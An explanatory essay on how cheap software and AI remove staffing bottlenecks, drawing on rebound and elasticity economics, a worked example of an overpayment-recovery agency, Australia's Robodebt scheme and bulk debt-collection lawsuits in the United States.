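# How removing a labor bottleneck through AI changes what organizations choose to do

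## What a labor bottleneck is and what happens when it goes

A labor bottleneck is a stage of work where the number of available staff limits how much an organization can do. A tax office may have the legal power to audit every return but employ only enough auditors for one in a hundred. A bank may want to examine every suspicious payment but have only enough staff to examine a few. Such organizations could legally do far more than they do, but they lack the staff. For the same reason, some lawyers regard the expense of following a suspect around the clock as a real restraint on the police.

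Software has lifted some of these limits and AI is lifting more. The effect can be abrupt. Australia's welfare agency, for example, went from about 20,000 debt checks a year to about 20,000 letters a week. But when a process gets cheaper, an organization could also do the same amount as before and keep the savings. Economists have studied that choice since the nineteenth century, mostly for fuel, and their terms also apply to audits, letters and target files with a few changes.

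### Unit cost, rebound and elasticity

The unit cost of an action is what one more of it (a check, a letter, a search, a target file) costs the organization. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that a lower unit cost can increase total use of the resource being saved. He expected more efficient engines to deplete Britain's coal reserves faster, while many people at the time expected them to make the reserves last longer. He pointed out that Thomas Savery's early steam engine wasted so much heat that it was too expensive to run, and so it burned practically no coal. People used better engines for more work. In Scottish ironmaking, by his figures, the coal needed per ton of iron fell to less than a third while total coal consumption grew tenfold, which implies that iron output grew more than thirtyfold. Economists now call this the Jevons paradox. Jevons thought labor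 followed the same rule. Using the example of the seamstress with a sewing machine, he argued that machinery puts people out of work at first, but demand for the cheaper product then employs more of them than before.

The Scottish figures do not isolate the effect of efficiency, because railways, population and trade all grew in the same decades. Modern energy research tries to isolate it, and its central term is rebound, which means growth in use that cancels part of the saving from greater efficiency. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015) illustrate rebound in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* with an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours a year. A more efficient design should save 10 kilowatt-hours. If the owner then runs it more and uses 1 extra kilowatt-hour, the rebound is 10 percent. If rebound exceeds 100 percent, total use rises, which energy economists call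 backfire.

The size of the rebound depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the amount used when the unit cost rises by 1 percent. It is normally negative, since people use more of a thing as it gets cheaper. With an elasticity of −0.5, a 1 percent fall in unit cost raises use by about 0.5 percent, so spending falls by only about 0.5 percent and half the expected saving disappears. With an elasticity of −2, use grows by about 2 percent and spending rises by about 1 percent. Total spending is E = p × Q(p), where p is the unit cost and Q the amount used, and its rate of change with p is Q × (1 + ε), where ε is the elasticity. A small fall in p therefore raises total spending only if ε is below −1, which most writers, leaving off the minus sign, call an elasticity greater than one.

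*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), a theoretical paper on the AI market, applies this condition to firms that buy the use of AI models. It adds that when the price falls, firms also redesign their systems so that each task uses more AI, which shifts the demand curve. An elasticity estimated before the redesign would therefore understate the growth in AI use.

Most elasticity estimates for energy are well below one. Gillingham and colleagues selected the better-designed studies of driving, gasoline and household electricity in rich countries and found elasticities of roughly 0.05 to 0.40, with most of the implied rebounds between 5 and 25 percent. They found little support for backfire, but acknowledged that the evidence is weakest for effects through economic growth, which were what Jevons had in mind.

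Older industrial data give much larger numbers. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, estimated that the American elasticity of demand was 2.1 for cotton cloth in 1810, 3.5 for steel in 1860 and 6.8 for cars in 1910. By the late twentieth or early twenty-first century, all three had fallen below 0.2. Bessen says the estimates are very rough, but the explanation for the decline is good. It goes back to the French engineer Jules Dupuit, who observed in 1844 that buyers put the same good to uses of differing value. When stone gets cheaper, people who already build with it save money, and others start to pave roads with it. A price cut adds many new uses when the price is high but few when it is already low, because most uses are by then affordable. Over the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but cloth consumption rose a hundredfold,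 so the mills hired more workers. Later, productivity grew faster than demand, and the mills cut jobs.

Available estimates of the price elasticity of demand for AI are near or below one. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) report that the price of matching the best AI performance available in 2023 had fallen about a thousandfold. Using day-to-day price differences between companies that sell access to the same model, they found an elasticity just above one for any single seller's offer. That figure includes customers who switch to a cheaper seller without adding to total use, so the response of the whole market is presumably smaller, and the paper finds limited scope for a Jevons effect in the short run. *State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic on the model marketplace OpenRouter, also describes overall demand as inelastic, meaning an elasticity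 below one, but it found that some very cheap, fast models spread into far more tasks and their total use rose. Both studies deal mainly with developers and firms that buy AI by the unit of text. What a benefits agency or an army does once it has AI is a separate question, and the answer depends only partly on the model's price.

### Two reasons for stopping

Elasticity is suited to describing an organization that stops where cost equals value. The organization starts with its most promising case and works down the list to the marginal case, the least promising one still worth acting on, whose value just covers its unit cost. If the unit cost falls a little, the organization goes a little further down the list.

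An organization with a labor bottleneck stops taking cases while the next one is still worth a good deal more than it costs, because nobody is free to handle it. Its pent-up demand is the set of cases it already thought worth their cost but lacked the staff to take. While the bottleneck lasts, a small fall in unit cost doesn't change volume, because five clerks with cheaper stationery still get through the same number of files. When the staff limit goes, volume jumps to the point where one more case would cost as much as it is worth. Anyone who had measured the elasticity of volume to unit cost beforehand would have found it to be zero and forecast no growth.

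A firm in a competitive market would be expected to hire if it had worthwhile cases waiting, so a long-standing backlog there may mean that the cases are worth less than the managers think. A public body may be unable to hire, because a legislature may fix its headcount and the money it recovers may go to the treasury instead of the office that recovered it. Some skills also take years to teach. If an agency's budget is fixed rather than its headcount, it does more checks as they get cheaper and spends the same sum until it runs out of cases worth checking.

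*Judgement in the Age of Jev* (Hill, 2026) gives the closest account of pent-up demand for AI inside organizations. Jev is a commercial AI model, named after Jevons, that gives other software quick scores and classifications at low cost. Hill hypothesizes that organizations will carry out many more evaluations if machine evaluation becomes cheap and fast enough, there is substantial "latent demand" for it, and other costs do not dominate. For example, a firm that used to sample a tenth of its transactions could check them all, or it might assess a proposal on twenty criteria instead of three.

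Hill also sets out when this would not happen. The organization may have little unmet demand, or extra checks may have little value. Law or professional rules may prevent the change, or managers may not trust the machine. The model's price may also hardly matter if people must still do costly work around it, such as assembling the evidence, setting the criteria, handling exceptions and correcting mistakes. This last condition seems the most likely to apply, because a thousandfold fall in the price of running a model reduces the unit cost of a finished check by much less. Hill's paper is conceptual and has no data, so the size of pent-up demand has to be estimated from cases.

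### A worked example

A hypothetical agency recovers overpayments and has 100,000 possible cases. Their value to the agency falls evenly from $1,000 for the best case to $0 for the last, so case n is worth 1,000 − n/100 dollars. A manual check costs $200. The staff can check 5,000 cases a year, and they choose the most valuable ones.

If the agency could hire freely at the same cost, it would handle 80,000 cases, the point at which a case is worth only $200. If software then cut the cost per case to $2, the agency would handle 99,800.

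| | Checks | Unit cost | Total spending | Value of marginal case | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual checks, limited staff | 5,000 | $200 | $1 million | $950 | $975 |
| Manual checks, no staff limit | 80,000 | $200 | $16 million | $200 | $600 |
| Software checks, no staff limit | 99,800 | $2 | $0.2 million | $2 | $501 |

The agency goes straight from the first row to the last. Volume rises twentyfold, spending falls by four-fifths, and the average case is worth about half what it was. Of the 94,800 added checks, 75,000 would have been worth doing at the old cost, and the other 19,800 are worth doing only at the lower cost.

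Elasticity is almost no help in predicting this. For values spread evenly between zero and b, Bessen derives an elasticity of p/(b − p), which at $200 is 200/800, or 0.25. It exceeds one only while a check costs more than $500. The usual measure of rebound is no more helpful. At the old volume, the software would have cost $10,000 a year, a saving of $990,000. The agency spends $199,600 instead, so the extra checks use up $189,600 of the saving, a rebound of about 19 percent. That figure would be unremarkable in energy studies, although the agency now checks twenty times as many people as before. Rebound measured in money can miss growth in the number of people affected, and it can miss more as the unit cost falls more steeply.

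Now suppose that some checks wrongly flag people who owe nothing and end in a demand for payment. If these false positives make up 2 percent of the first 5,000 cases and 20 percent of the larger set, their number rises from 100 to about 20,000. The added volume alone would have raised it to about 2,000, and the higher error rate multiplies that by ten. These percentages, like the agency, are invented, but some rise in the error rate is plausible for two reasons. The cases at the top of the list often have the clearest evidence, and a $2 check may well be cruder than a $200 one.

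All of this assumes that the software finishes the job. The agency might instead keep human review, in which a person checks a machine's proposal before the organization acts on it. If a review takes a quarter as long as a full manual check, the same staff can clear 20,000 cases, and volume rises fourfold instead of twentyfold. Review then becomes the next bottleneck, the stage that limits the whole process once the earlier limit has gone. With 80,000 proposals waiting, managers will want shorter reviews. Cutting reviews to a twentieth of the old checking time would nearly remove the limit, but reviews that short would probably involve little scrutiny.

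### What an organization can do with the freed labor

The hypothetical agency worked down its list, but it could have cut staff, kept to 5,000 checks and saved nearly the whole million. Labor economists have long disputed whether automation usually ends that way. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), demand for an occupation grows when demand for its tasks is price-elastic and technology cannot easily replace the people who do them. If the software can do the entire check, the second condition fails, and the number of checks can grow twentyfold without creating any new jobs for checkers.

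The agency could also have checked the same people more often, every month instead of once a year. Hill expects a similar move from periodic review to continuous checking when evaluation takes little work. A count of the people the agency deals with would stay the same, even though it would contact each of them twelve times as often.

The table describes accepting weaker cases, which is different from lowering the standard of proof. A $20 debt can rest on perfect records and a $900 debt on a guess. An agency with room for 5,000 cases has a reason to avoid guesses, because each failed case takes a place that a sound one could have had. Once a check costs $2 and places are unlimited, a failed case costs the agency almost nothing unless the person appeals. Having a second model check the first may help less than it seems to. Hill cites a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine leading language models,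 acting as judges, together provided about as much information as two independent votes.

An organization can also start something new. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) argues that as software gets cheaper to write, programs for one person or a passing need become worth writing. According to the paper, whether demand will outgrow the saving in the long run is still an empirical question. New activity is the hardest response to forecast because there is no earlier volume to compare it with.

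In practice, organizations mix these responses and tend to change other things at the same time, which makes it hard to tell how much of the result the technology caused. Gillingham and colleagues, who met the same difficulty with appliances, separate a pure gain in efficiency, with everything else about the product held constant, from one bundled with other changes. In a Mexican program that subsidized new appliances, households that replaced an old refrigerator cut their electricity use by only 7 percent, and those that replaced an air conditioner used more than before. The new machines may have been bigger or quieter, and the subsidy left people with more money to spend, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of efficiency alone. Similarly, a government that buys data-matching software may set a savings target and rewrite the rules of evidence in the same year, and all three changes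 contribute to the growth in letters that follows.

The agency's sum also counts only its own costs and gains, leaving out the hours a person spends looking for old payslips or the fee for a lawyer. Part of the fall from $200 to $2 may even come from shifting such costs to other people. If the $200 paid a clerk to telephone employers and the $2 pays for a letter telling the recipient to do it, the recipient now does the same work unpaid. This is burden shifting, in which an organization moves work or cost to the people or firms it acts on. If each of the 99,800 people spent $60 worth of time on a reply, together they would bear about $6 million, thirty times what the agency spends.

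Economists usually worry little about rebound, which makes sense for air conditioners. The owner chooses to run the machine longer and enjoys the cool air, so society loses only if the costs to outsiders exceed the private gains, as Gillingham and colleagues put it. But the recipient of a repayment demand never chose it, and much of what the agency gains is money the recipient loses. Some of the added demands will be fair ones that the agency had lacked the staff to pursue, and the public has an interest in those because it pays for the benefits. Still, unless appeals, courts or compensation make the agency bear part of the recipients' costs, it has no financial reason to stop before case number 99,800.

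## Welfare debts in Australia: from 20,000 checks a year to 20,000 letters a week

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government demanded repayments from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients under a program the press called Robodebt. The Department of Human Services ran it through Centrelink, which pays unemployment and other benefits. The software compared two sets of income records, did simple arithmetic and sent letters, all without machine learning. Robodebt is still one of the clearest cases of software removing a labor bottleneck, because a lack of staff had limited the department's checks for years and official inquiries have published many of its internal figures and emails.

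### How officers checked a case by hand

Most Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients report those earnings to Centrelink, while employers tell the tax office how much they paid each worker over the year. The department had been comparing the two since 1991. If the tax figure was much higher than the total a person had declared, Centrelink might have overpaid them.

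Glenn (2017), in *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*, reported that this matching produced roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year. Glenn was then the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, the official who investigates complaints about federal agencies. The department ranked the discrepancies by risk, based on the size of the gap and how long the person had been on benefits, and its officers investigated about 20,000 of the highest-ranked.

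An officer first asked the person for payslips, under a legal notice if necessary. If the payslips didn't come or didn't settle the matter, the officer used the department's legal powers to get payroll records from the employer, and then typed the earnings for each fortnight into a debt calculator. The officer could spread the tax office's annual income figure evenly over the period only after trying "every possible means" of finding the real figures. The department warned in its guidelines that this averaging could give a wrong result for people who had worked for part of the year or whose pay had varied.

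Most of the discrepancies went unreviewed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reproduces an October 2014 email in which a manager described "the large number of matches we create with no capacity to complete". An analysis later that month counted 866,857 such matches from three financial years. According to another internal email, 260,000 people had discrepancies that year and there was capacity for about 30,000 reviews, so the figure of 20,000 checks a year is only approximate. The managers saw the rest as work they would do if they had the capacity. One of them, Mark Withnell, guessed that clearing the backlog would save nearly A$1 billion over four years.

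### The two changes that removed the limit

The department proposed to calculate debts automatically from the tax data and to stop checking them with employers. According to Information Age, the department aimed to carry out as many interventions in a week as it previously had in a year.

After a pilot in early 2015, officers spent the year from July 2015 applying the new rules by hand to the 100,000 next riskiest cases. The online system started with about 1,000 cases in July 2016 and went into full operation that September. It soon produced about 20,000 letters a week, according to *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, a paper by Meers, Durvasula and colleagues at the Ombudsman's office.

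The letter gave the recipient 21 days to go online and confirm or correct the income figures. A reminder followed if the person did nothing. If they still didn't respond, the software calculated a debt from the tax data, usually added a 10 percent recovery fee and sent a demand. The department could then pass the debt to a private collector.

Two decisions made this scale possible. The department stopped using its powers to get pay records from employers and left recipients to find them. If recipients did not provide the records, it now averaged their annual income by default, which officers had previously done only as a last resort. Meers and colleagues call the decision to accept averaged data "fundamental to the efficiency and scale of the system", because officers no longer had to obtain the fortnightly figures.

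The first decision shifted the burden onto recipients. The department had always asked people for payslips, but an officer with legal powers had backed up the request. Recipients now had to find and enter the figures themselves, for jobs they had held up to six years earlier. The tax office required people with simple tax affairs to keep records for only two years, and nobody had warned them that Centrelink might ask for older ones. Some former employers had closed or refused to help. Many recipients had left the benefit system years before, so the letters went to old addresses or to online accounts they rarely opened. Until January 2017, the letter didn't give the compliance team's phone number.

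Going online could also make things worse. A security guard whom Glenn calls Mr S saw that the annual income on the screen was correct and confirmed it. He didn't know that confirming it would let the system average it. He received a demand for $3,777.43, which the department reduced to zero after he asked for a reassessment and updated his income details.

### Letters, assessments and debts

At 20,000 letters a week, the department would have sent 1.04 million in a year, 52 times the number of cases its officers used to investigate. It expected to carry out about 783,000 assessments in the financial year 2016–17, 39 times the old number. Public accounts often confuse these figures with the number of debts. LSJ, a legal magazine, described the weekly letters as automated debt notifications, but in a first letter the department only asked about a discrepancy. An assessment covered the process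 from that letter to a decision, which could be that the person owed nothing.

| What the figure counts | Number | Compared with 20,000 manual checks a year |
|---|---|---|
| First letters, late 2016 | 20,000 a week, or 1.04 million a year | 52 times |
| Assessments expected in 2016–17 | 783,000 | 39 times |
| People with unlawful debts, July 2015 to November 2019 | 433,000, or about 100,000 a year | 5 times |

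Only the last row, which uses the Federal Court's count of people, describes an outcome over several years. About a fifth of the old investigations had found no debt, so the rise is roughly sixfold if the count is compared with earlier debts instead of earlier checks. The count probably leaves out some people whose debts were based on real pay records, but the growth would be well below 39 times even if they were included.

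The department didn't sustain the pace behind the two larger ratios. It paused the system in January 2017, four months after full operation began, amid heavy public criticism. The expected 783,000 assessments included a backlog of discrepancies stored over several years. With roughly 300,000 new discrepancies a year, the department could have sustained no more than 15 times its old volume after clearing that backlog. With a baseline of 30,000 manual reviews, the two larger ratios would fall to about 35 for letters and 26 for assessments.

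Robodebt was also a small part of the department's debt work. In 2016 the department sent debt notices of all kinds to about 1.57 million people, of whom 126,571, or 8 percent, received one under the online system.

### How averaging creates a false debt

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the financial year, $26,000 in total, and then loses her job. For the other 13 fortnights she correctly reports no earnings and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. In this simplified version of the real income test, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 in a fortnight. She earns nothing while on the benefit, so she is entitled to all of it.

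Now suppose her employer has told the tax office that she worked there all year. The software divides $26,000 by 26 and assumes that she earned $1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she had no job. On $1,000 she would lose half of $900, or $450, and be entitled to only $50. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of $450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or $5,850 in total, and the recovery fee adds $585. She owes none of this, even though the annual income and the division are correct.

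Averaging causes the mistake by moving income from the months when she worked to the months when she drew the benefit. For someone like her, it can only increase the supposed debt. For someone with irregular earnings who was on benefits all year, it can increase or reduce it, and Glenn found that some people benefited. Correct employment dates would have protected the woman, because the software averaged income only over the period the employer had reported. They might not protect a student who worked for two weeks in each vacation, because an employer could report that work as one continuous job.

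Glenn describes a real case much like the example. Ms H left a job in November 2010, moved away and claimed unemployment benefit, telling Centrelink at the time that she had stopped work. The tax data showed her in the job for the whole year, and in 2016 she received a demand for $5,874.53. The business had changed hands several times and she couldn't get payslips. When she asked whether Centrelink could contact the employer, staff told her that was her responsibility. Her debt also eventually went to zero.

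The department had some idea that averaging overstated debts. An internal paper from December 2014, which the National Anti-Corruption Commission found among the planning documents, recorded that averaging increased debts by about 13 percent. In 2017 the department told the Ombudsman's office that it had not modeled how many debts were likely to be too high or too low.

### Why the Ombudsman called the debts accurate

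Glenn concluded in April 2017 that the debts were accurate, given what the department knew when it made each decision. Meers and colleagues added that the method of calculation hadn't changed, although the quality of the information used had.

This view had some basis. The department was matching the same data as before and had used averages in some cases since the early 1980s. About 20 percent of the people it contacted turned out to have no debt, close to the rate under the manual process. Glenn objected when critics called this an error rate, on the grounds that asking someone to explain a discrepancy isn't a mistake.

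The steady 20 percent is weak evidence that the debts were sound, however. It counts people who gave an explanation that the department accepted. Someone who never saw the letter, or who confirmed a correct annual figure as Mr S did, was recorded as owing money. The department was also checking cases much further down its risk ranking than before, and Glenn acknowledged that the added cases might include more that were not debts. If so, the share of cases closed without a debt should have risen. It stayed the same, which may mean that many false debts went uncorrected.

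"Accurate" meant that the software calculated correctly from the figures it had. The legal question was whether those figures proved a debt. Social security law assessed income fortnight by fortnight, and an annual average doesn't show what a person earned in each fortnight. The department's old method had mostly avoided this problem because officers usually obtained real pay records first. Once the department stopped seeking those records, averaging became the basis for a mass program.

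Officials had also kept the Ombudsman from fully understanding the legal advice. In November 2014, a policy official at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had advised that averaging was not consistent with the legislation and that debts based on it could not be defended in a tribunal or court. A lawyer there reached a similar, more cautious conclusion in December. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell, who worked at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the proposal. It also found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. A royal commission, a formal public inquiry, had earlier found that Wilson's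 department told the Ombudsman the 2014 advice concerned a different version of the plan.

The program resumed after the Ombudsman's investigation and ran until late 2019. While it operated, a federal appeals tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt, but the department kept using it. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, told the department that aspects of the process broke social security law. In November the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaged income alone. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), a Federal Court judgment, records the government's admission that it had no proper legal basis for such debts.

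### What the program cost

According to Beach, the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly $4,070 each. It recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by reducing their current benefits and taking their tax refunds. In 2020 it decided to cancel all debts based wholly or partly on averages and to repay the money.

The government had budgeted for savings of $4.7 billion, AAP reported, but the program saved about $406 million. The royal commission put the cost of running the program, suspending it and winding it back at $971 million. The net cost was therefore about $565 million, the figure the responsible minister quoted in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*.

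People who had received the demands shared about $112 million in 2022 under a first class action settlement, and the Federal Court approved a further $475 million in June 2026. The new settlement covers a claim that officials misused their public powers. It also covers people who suffered psychiatric illness because of the death of someone pursued for a debt, and Beach refers to many documented deaths connected with the demands. About 125,000 people have registered for a share, and the total cost to the government is more than $2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, while people who choose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

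Court cases and compensation therefore made the government bear part of the burden it had shifted to recipients. But most of these costs came after the program had ended, too late to discourage the department from sending more letters in 2016.

### How much of the harm came from automation

Some observers blame people rather than the software. In RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, the researcher Nataliya Ilyushina argues that the failure lay in human judgment about what a machine could do. The Australian Academy of the Humanities likewise points to decisions about who should carry the burden. Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission, described a rushed program, little interest in whether it was legal, and officials who went to great lengths "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". A debt based only on an average would have been unlawful even if a clerk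 had calculated it by hand.

Between July 2015 and June 2016, officers handled 100,000 cases under the new rules, without employer records and with averages for people who didn't respond. That was roughly five times the earlier 20,000 a year, and the department did it before it had an online system. The change of rules probably accounts for much of the increase, but the department may also have added staff, and no published figure separates the two effects. The expected further increase to 783,000 cases, nearly eight times as many, depended on the software.

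The department never tried the software with the old rules. It could have sent just as many first letters, but officers would still have had to obtain payroll records whenever people failed to supply them, and that work would have been the next bottleneck. The results make the new rules look even more important. An average of about 100,000 people a year had unlawful debts, which is close to the number of cases officers were already handling by hand in 2015–16.

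These figures make it hard to blame automation for most of the false debts. But the unlawful rule is hard to separate from automation, because the department adopted it in order to automate. According to Meers and colleagues, the department settled for averaged tax data so that the system could raise a debt without waiting for the recipient's pay records. Automation was attractive because the department was short of staff, and the promised savings depended on clearing far more cases than the staff could.

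The software also removed a chance to catch mistakes. During the manual year, everyone who responded spoke to an officer, who could listen to an explanation and enter the right figures. An officer could also see that a person who had declared wages from "Maccas" had worked at McDonald's. The online system could treat the two names as different employers and count the same income as undeclared. According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the royal commission called the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm. That seems right for the people who responded, but people who never saw the letter gained little from having officers in 2015–16, because the officers also averaged their income.

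### What the government has changed since

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made two recommendations specifically about automated decisions. Recommendation 17.1 asks the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in its services. People affected should have a clear way to seek review, departments should explain the process in plain language on their websites, and independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. Recommendation 17.2 asks the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including their fairness and ease of use.

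In 2023 the government accepted all the recommendations at least in principle, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. The Attorney-General's Department then held a public consultation on the legal framework, and in July 2026 the government asked the Attorney-General to develop one. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reported that the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney introduced a bill on September 7, 2026, that would carry out both recommendations. The government was unlikely to support the bill because it was still consulting on its own version, according to an article on Chaney's website (2026).

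Changes aimed at the conduct of officials have gone further. The royal commission had recommended that new budget proposals state whether they need a change in the law and include any legal advice on that point, and that the law require public servants to help the Ombudsman. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission reported that the government had carried out the recommendations on budget proposals and on dealing with the Ombudsman, and made no new recommendations of its own. It investigated six people and found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four had not. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because key admissions they had made were not admissible in a criminal trial.

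*Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, by the legal scholar Terry Carney, argues that such reforms better protect individual rights but do little about the structural causes of harmful automation in welfare. Meanwhile, the government has looked for new uses for automation. In June 2026, Santow and Sacher (2026) criticized a bill that would allow automated decisions in the national disability insurance scheme with few safeguards, and said the bill should specify which kinds of decision are safe to automate.

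## Private debt collection: lawsuits, automatic dialing and AI callers

American debt collectors were automating their claims about ten years before Robodebt. Unlike a government department, which can order people to pay, a private collector has to persuade the debtor or win in court. Both used to take a lot of labor. Software has cut the work of preparing lawsuits and placing calls, and AI now holds some of the conversations.

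### Lawsuits in bulk

Banks sometimes sell unpaid loans they have given up on to debt buyers. These firms pay a small fraction of the face value, sometimes less than one cent on the dollar, and then try to collect the full amount. Debt buyers' purchases grew from $6 billion in 1993 to $98 billion in 2013, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts* (2020). Over the same period, debt suits in state courts rose from under 1.7 million to about 4 million a year, or from one in nine civil cases to one in four. Pew's *Debt Collection Lawsuits Surge to Pre-Pandemic Highs* (2025) puts the 2022 figure at up to 4.7 million.

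Most people don't contest these suits. Pew's 2020 study found that, where data were available, more than 70 percent ended in a default judgment, a ruling for the plaintiff that courts issue when the defendant doesn't respond, usually without examining the facts. Fewer than 10 percent of defendants had a lawyer, and the newest figure, in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026), is less than 4 percent. The default rate varies by state and was 56 percent in Massachusetts in 2025, according to GBH News' *Consumer debt collection cases spike 60 in two years in Mass courts* (2026).

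A typical suit therefore involves filing a standard form, paying a fee and waiting, a process that software handles well. The New York firm Cohen & Slamowitz used software to help prepare its cases, as ABA Journal's *NY Law Firm Has 14 Lawyers, But Files About 80,000 Suits* describes. The firm filed 59,708 suits in 2005 and 80,873 in 2008, according to Brooklyn Law School's *Debt collection litigation*. It had 14 lawyers, so the 2008 total equals about 23 suits per lawyer every working day.

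### Why small debts became worth a lawsuit

A debt buyer deciding whether to sue has already paid for the debt, so a suit is worthwhile if the money the buyer expects to recover exceeds the cost of suing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the buyer recovers an average of 20 cents for every dollar it sues over, and each suit costs $100 in court and delivery fees. If a lawyer's preparation adds $300, only debts above $2,000 are worth a suit. Software that does the preparation for $5 lowers that threshold to $525, but even free software couldn't lower it below $500, because the fees would remain.

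Stanford law professor David Freeman Engstrom also argues, in The New York Times' *It's Easier Than Ever for Debt Collectors to Take Consumers to Court* (2026), that technology has made it easier to buy and analyze large batches of overdue accounts, so collectors can profit from smaller balances. Small claims are common: Pew's 2025 article says that about half of debt suits in states with data have historically been for less than $2,000, and the Virginia Poverty Law Center (2025) found that more than half of Virginia's debt suits in 2024 were below that amount. Neither figure shows that the typical claim has become smaller, so Engstrom's explanation is plausible but not well measured.

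There is better evidence that collectors pursue cases with little chance of payment. After winning a judgment, a collector can ask a bank to hand over money from the debtor's account. Only 17,352 of the 79,469 such requests in the Virginia data produced any payment. In the rest, the debtor didn't bank there or had no money the collector could take, but the bank's staff still had to answer each request. This 78 percent failure rate suggests that debt buyers often can't tell people who won't pay from people who can't, although a trade association director told ABA Journal's *Debt-buying industry and lax court review are burying defendants in defaults* that they sue only those who won't.

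### Robo-signing

Courts usually want a sworn statement from somebody who knows about the debt. Once software could prepare the suits, these statements became the next bottleneck, and debt buyers often had no records to check them against. A woman in Los Angeles pawned her wedding ring to pay a judgment based on a spreadsheet containing little more than her name and some dollar amounts. The bank that had supposedly made the loan told her lawyer it had no record of her, ABA Journal reported.

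Collectors got around the bottleneck by robo-signing, in which employees signed large numbers of sworn statements without checking the records. Employees of Midland, one of the largest debt buyers, admitted signing up to 400 statements a day without reading them, according to *Debt Buyers, Part I* by Lori Swanson, Minnesota's former attorney general. That leaves 72 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. In 2011 a federal court in Ohio approved a class action settlement over Midland's statements, according to Orrick's *Ohio Federal Court Approves Robo-Signing Class Action Settlement* (2011). In *Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Richard Cordray*, the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates debt collection, accused JPMorgan Chase of using robo-signed statements in its own suits. He said the bank had also supplied debt buyers with more than 150,000 sworn statements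 for theirs.

Lawyers' review shrank in the same way. According to the complaint described in JD Supra's *CFPB Settles with Debt Collection Mill*, the Georgia law firm Frederick J. Hanna & Associates filed more than 350,000 suits between 2009 and 2013 with 8 to 16 lawyers, who rarely spent over a minute on each. The CFPB alleged that one lawyer signed over 130,000 suits in two years, or about 260 every working day. The firm dropped more than 40,000 suits in Georgia, and the CFPB believed this was often because the firm could not back them up. The firm settled for a $3.1 million penalty, about $9 per suit.

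Nobody knows what share of bulk suits target people who don't owe the debt. Most of the debts are probably real, and a missing document doesn't prove that a person owes nothing. Still, the courts' checks seem weak. *Debt collection lawsuits*, from The Journalist's Resource, describes a study of 88 Connecticut suits by debt buyers from 2021 and 2022. None met all the state's documentation rules, but most still ended in default judgments. Suits fared worse where judges did check the documents. In Fairfax County, Virginia, which had tightened its rules in 2008, Midland sought default judgments against 13 people it had sued on the same day. The court granted three and dismissed ten for insufficient documentation.

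### Whether AI explains the recent rise in lawsuits

Debt suits fell during the pandemic and have since climbed steeply. In Massachusetts they rose by more than 60 percent in two years, to 146,000 in 2025. Across a dozen states and territories, a category made up mostly of creditors' suits grew from about 86,000 cases in 2022 to more than 234,000 in 2025, according to preliminary figures in the National Center for State Courts' *Early data signals increased civil filings, decreased clearance rates in 2025*.

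Contract cases, which include debt suits, rose 21 percent in 2022 and 15 percent in 2023, while other civil cases did not. The center has suggested that AI is partly responsible. Diane Robinson, a researcher there, said in Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* that nothing in the economy explained the difference, but that courts did not know for certain whether AI did.

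ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, too late to have caused that year's increase. Contract cases also include evictions, which rose sharply after the pandemic. Law firms had been producing suits from templates since at least 2005, so a language model could save them little drafting work. AI may matter more in choosing which accounts to buy and sue over, but courts don't record whether it is used that way.

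The supply of unpaid debt explains more. New York had more than 300,000 debt suits a year from 2006 to 2008 but later had only a little over 100,000 a year, although the software was still there. ABA Journal attributes the drop to lenders tightening credit after the financial crisis, which left less debt for sale. GBH News cites experts who attribute the current rise to the end of pandemic relief, the lending practices of the largest creditors and a more aggressive push by banks and debt buyers. A few firms can make a large difference. One debt buyer, LVNV Funding, filed 10,727 suits in Virginia in 2023 and 32,353 in 2024, and a large purchase of debts could produce a jump like that without any new technology. Cheap preparation of lawsuits let such firms sue over whatever debts they bought, but it probably didn't determine when they bought them.

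Courts are now short of capacity and are closing fewer cases relative to the number coming in. Some have started using AI to check the paperwork. In early tests by the Los Angeles court and Stanford, reviewers with AI support took 33 percent less time and made 53 percent fewer errors than reviewers without it, according to Pew's 2026 article. At that speed, the same staff could review about 50 percent more filings. But LVNV alone filed nearly five times as many cases in 2025 as in 2019 in the four states with data.

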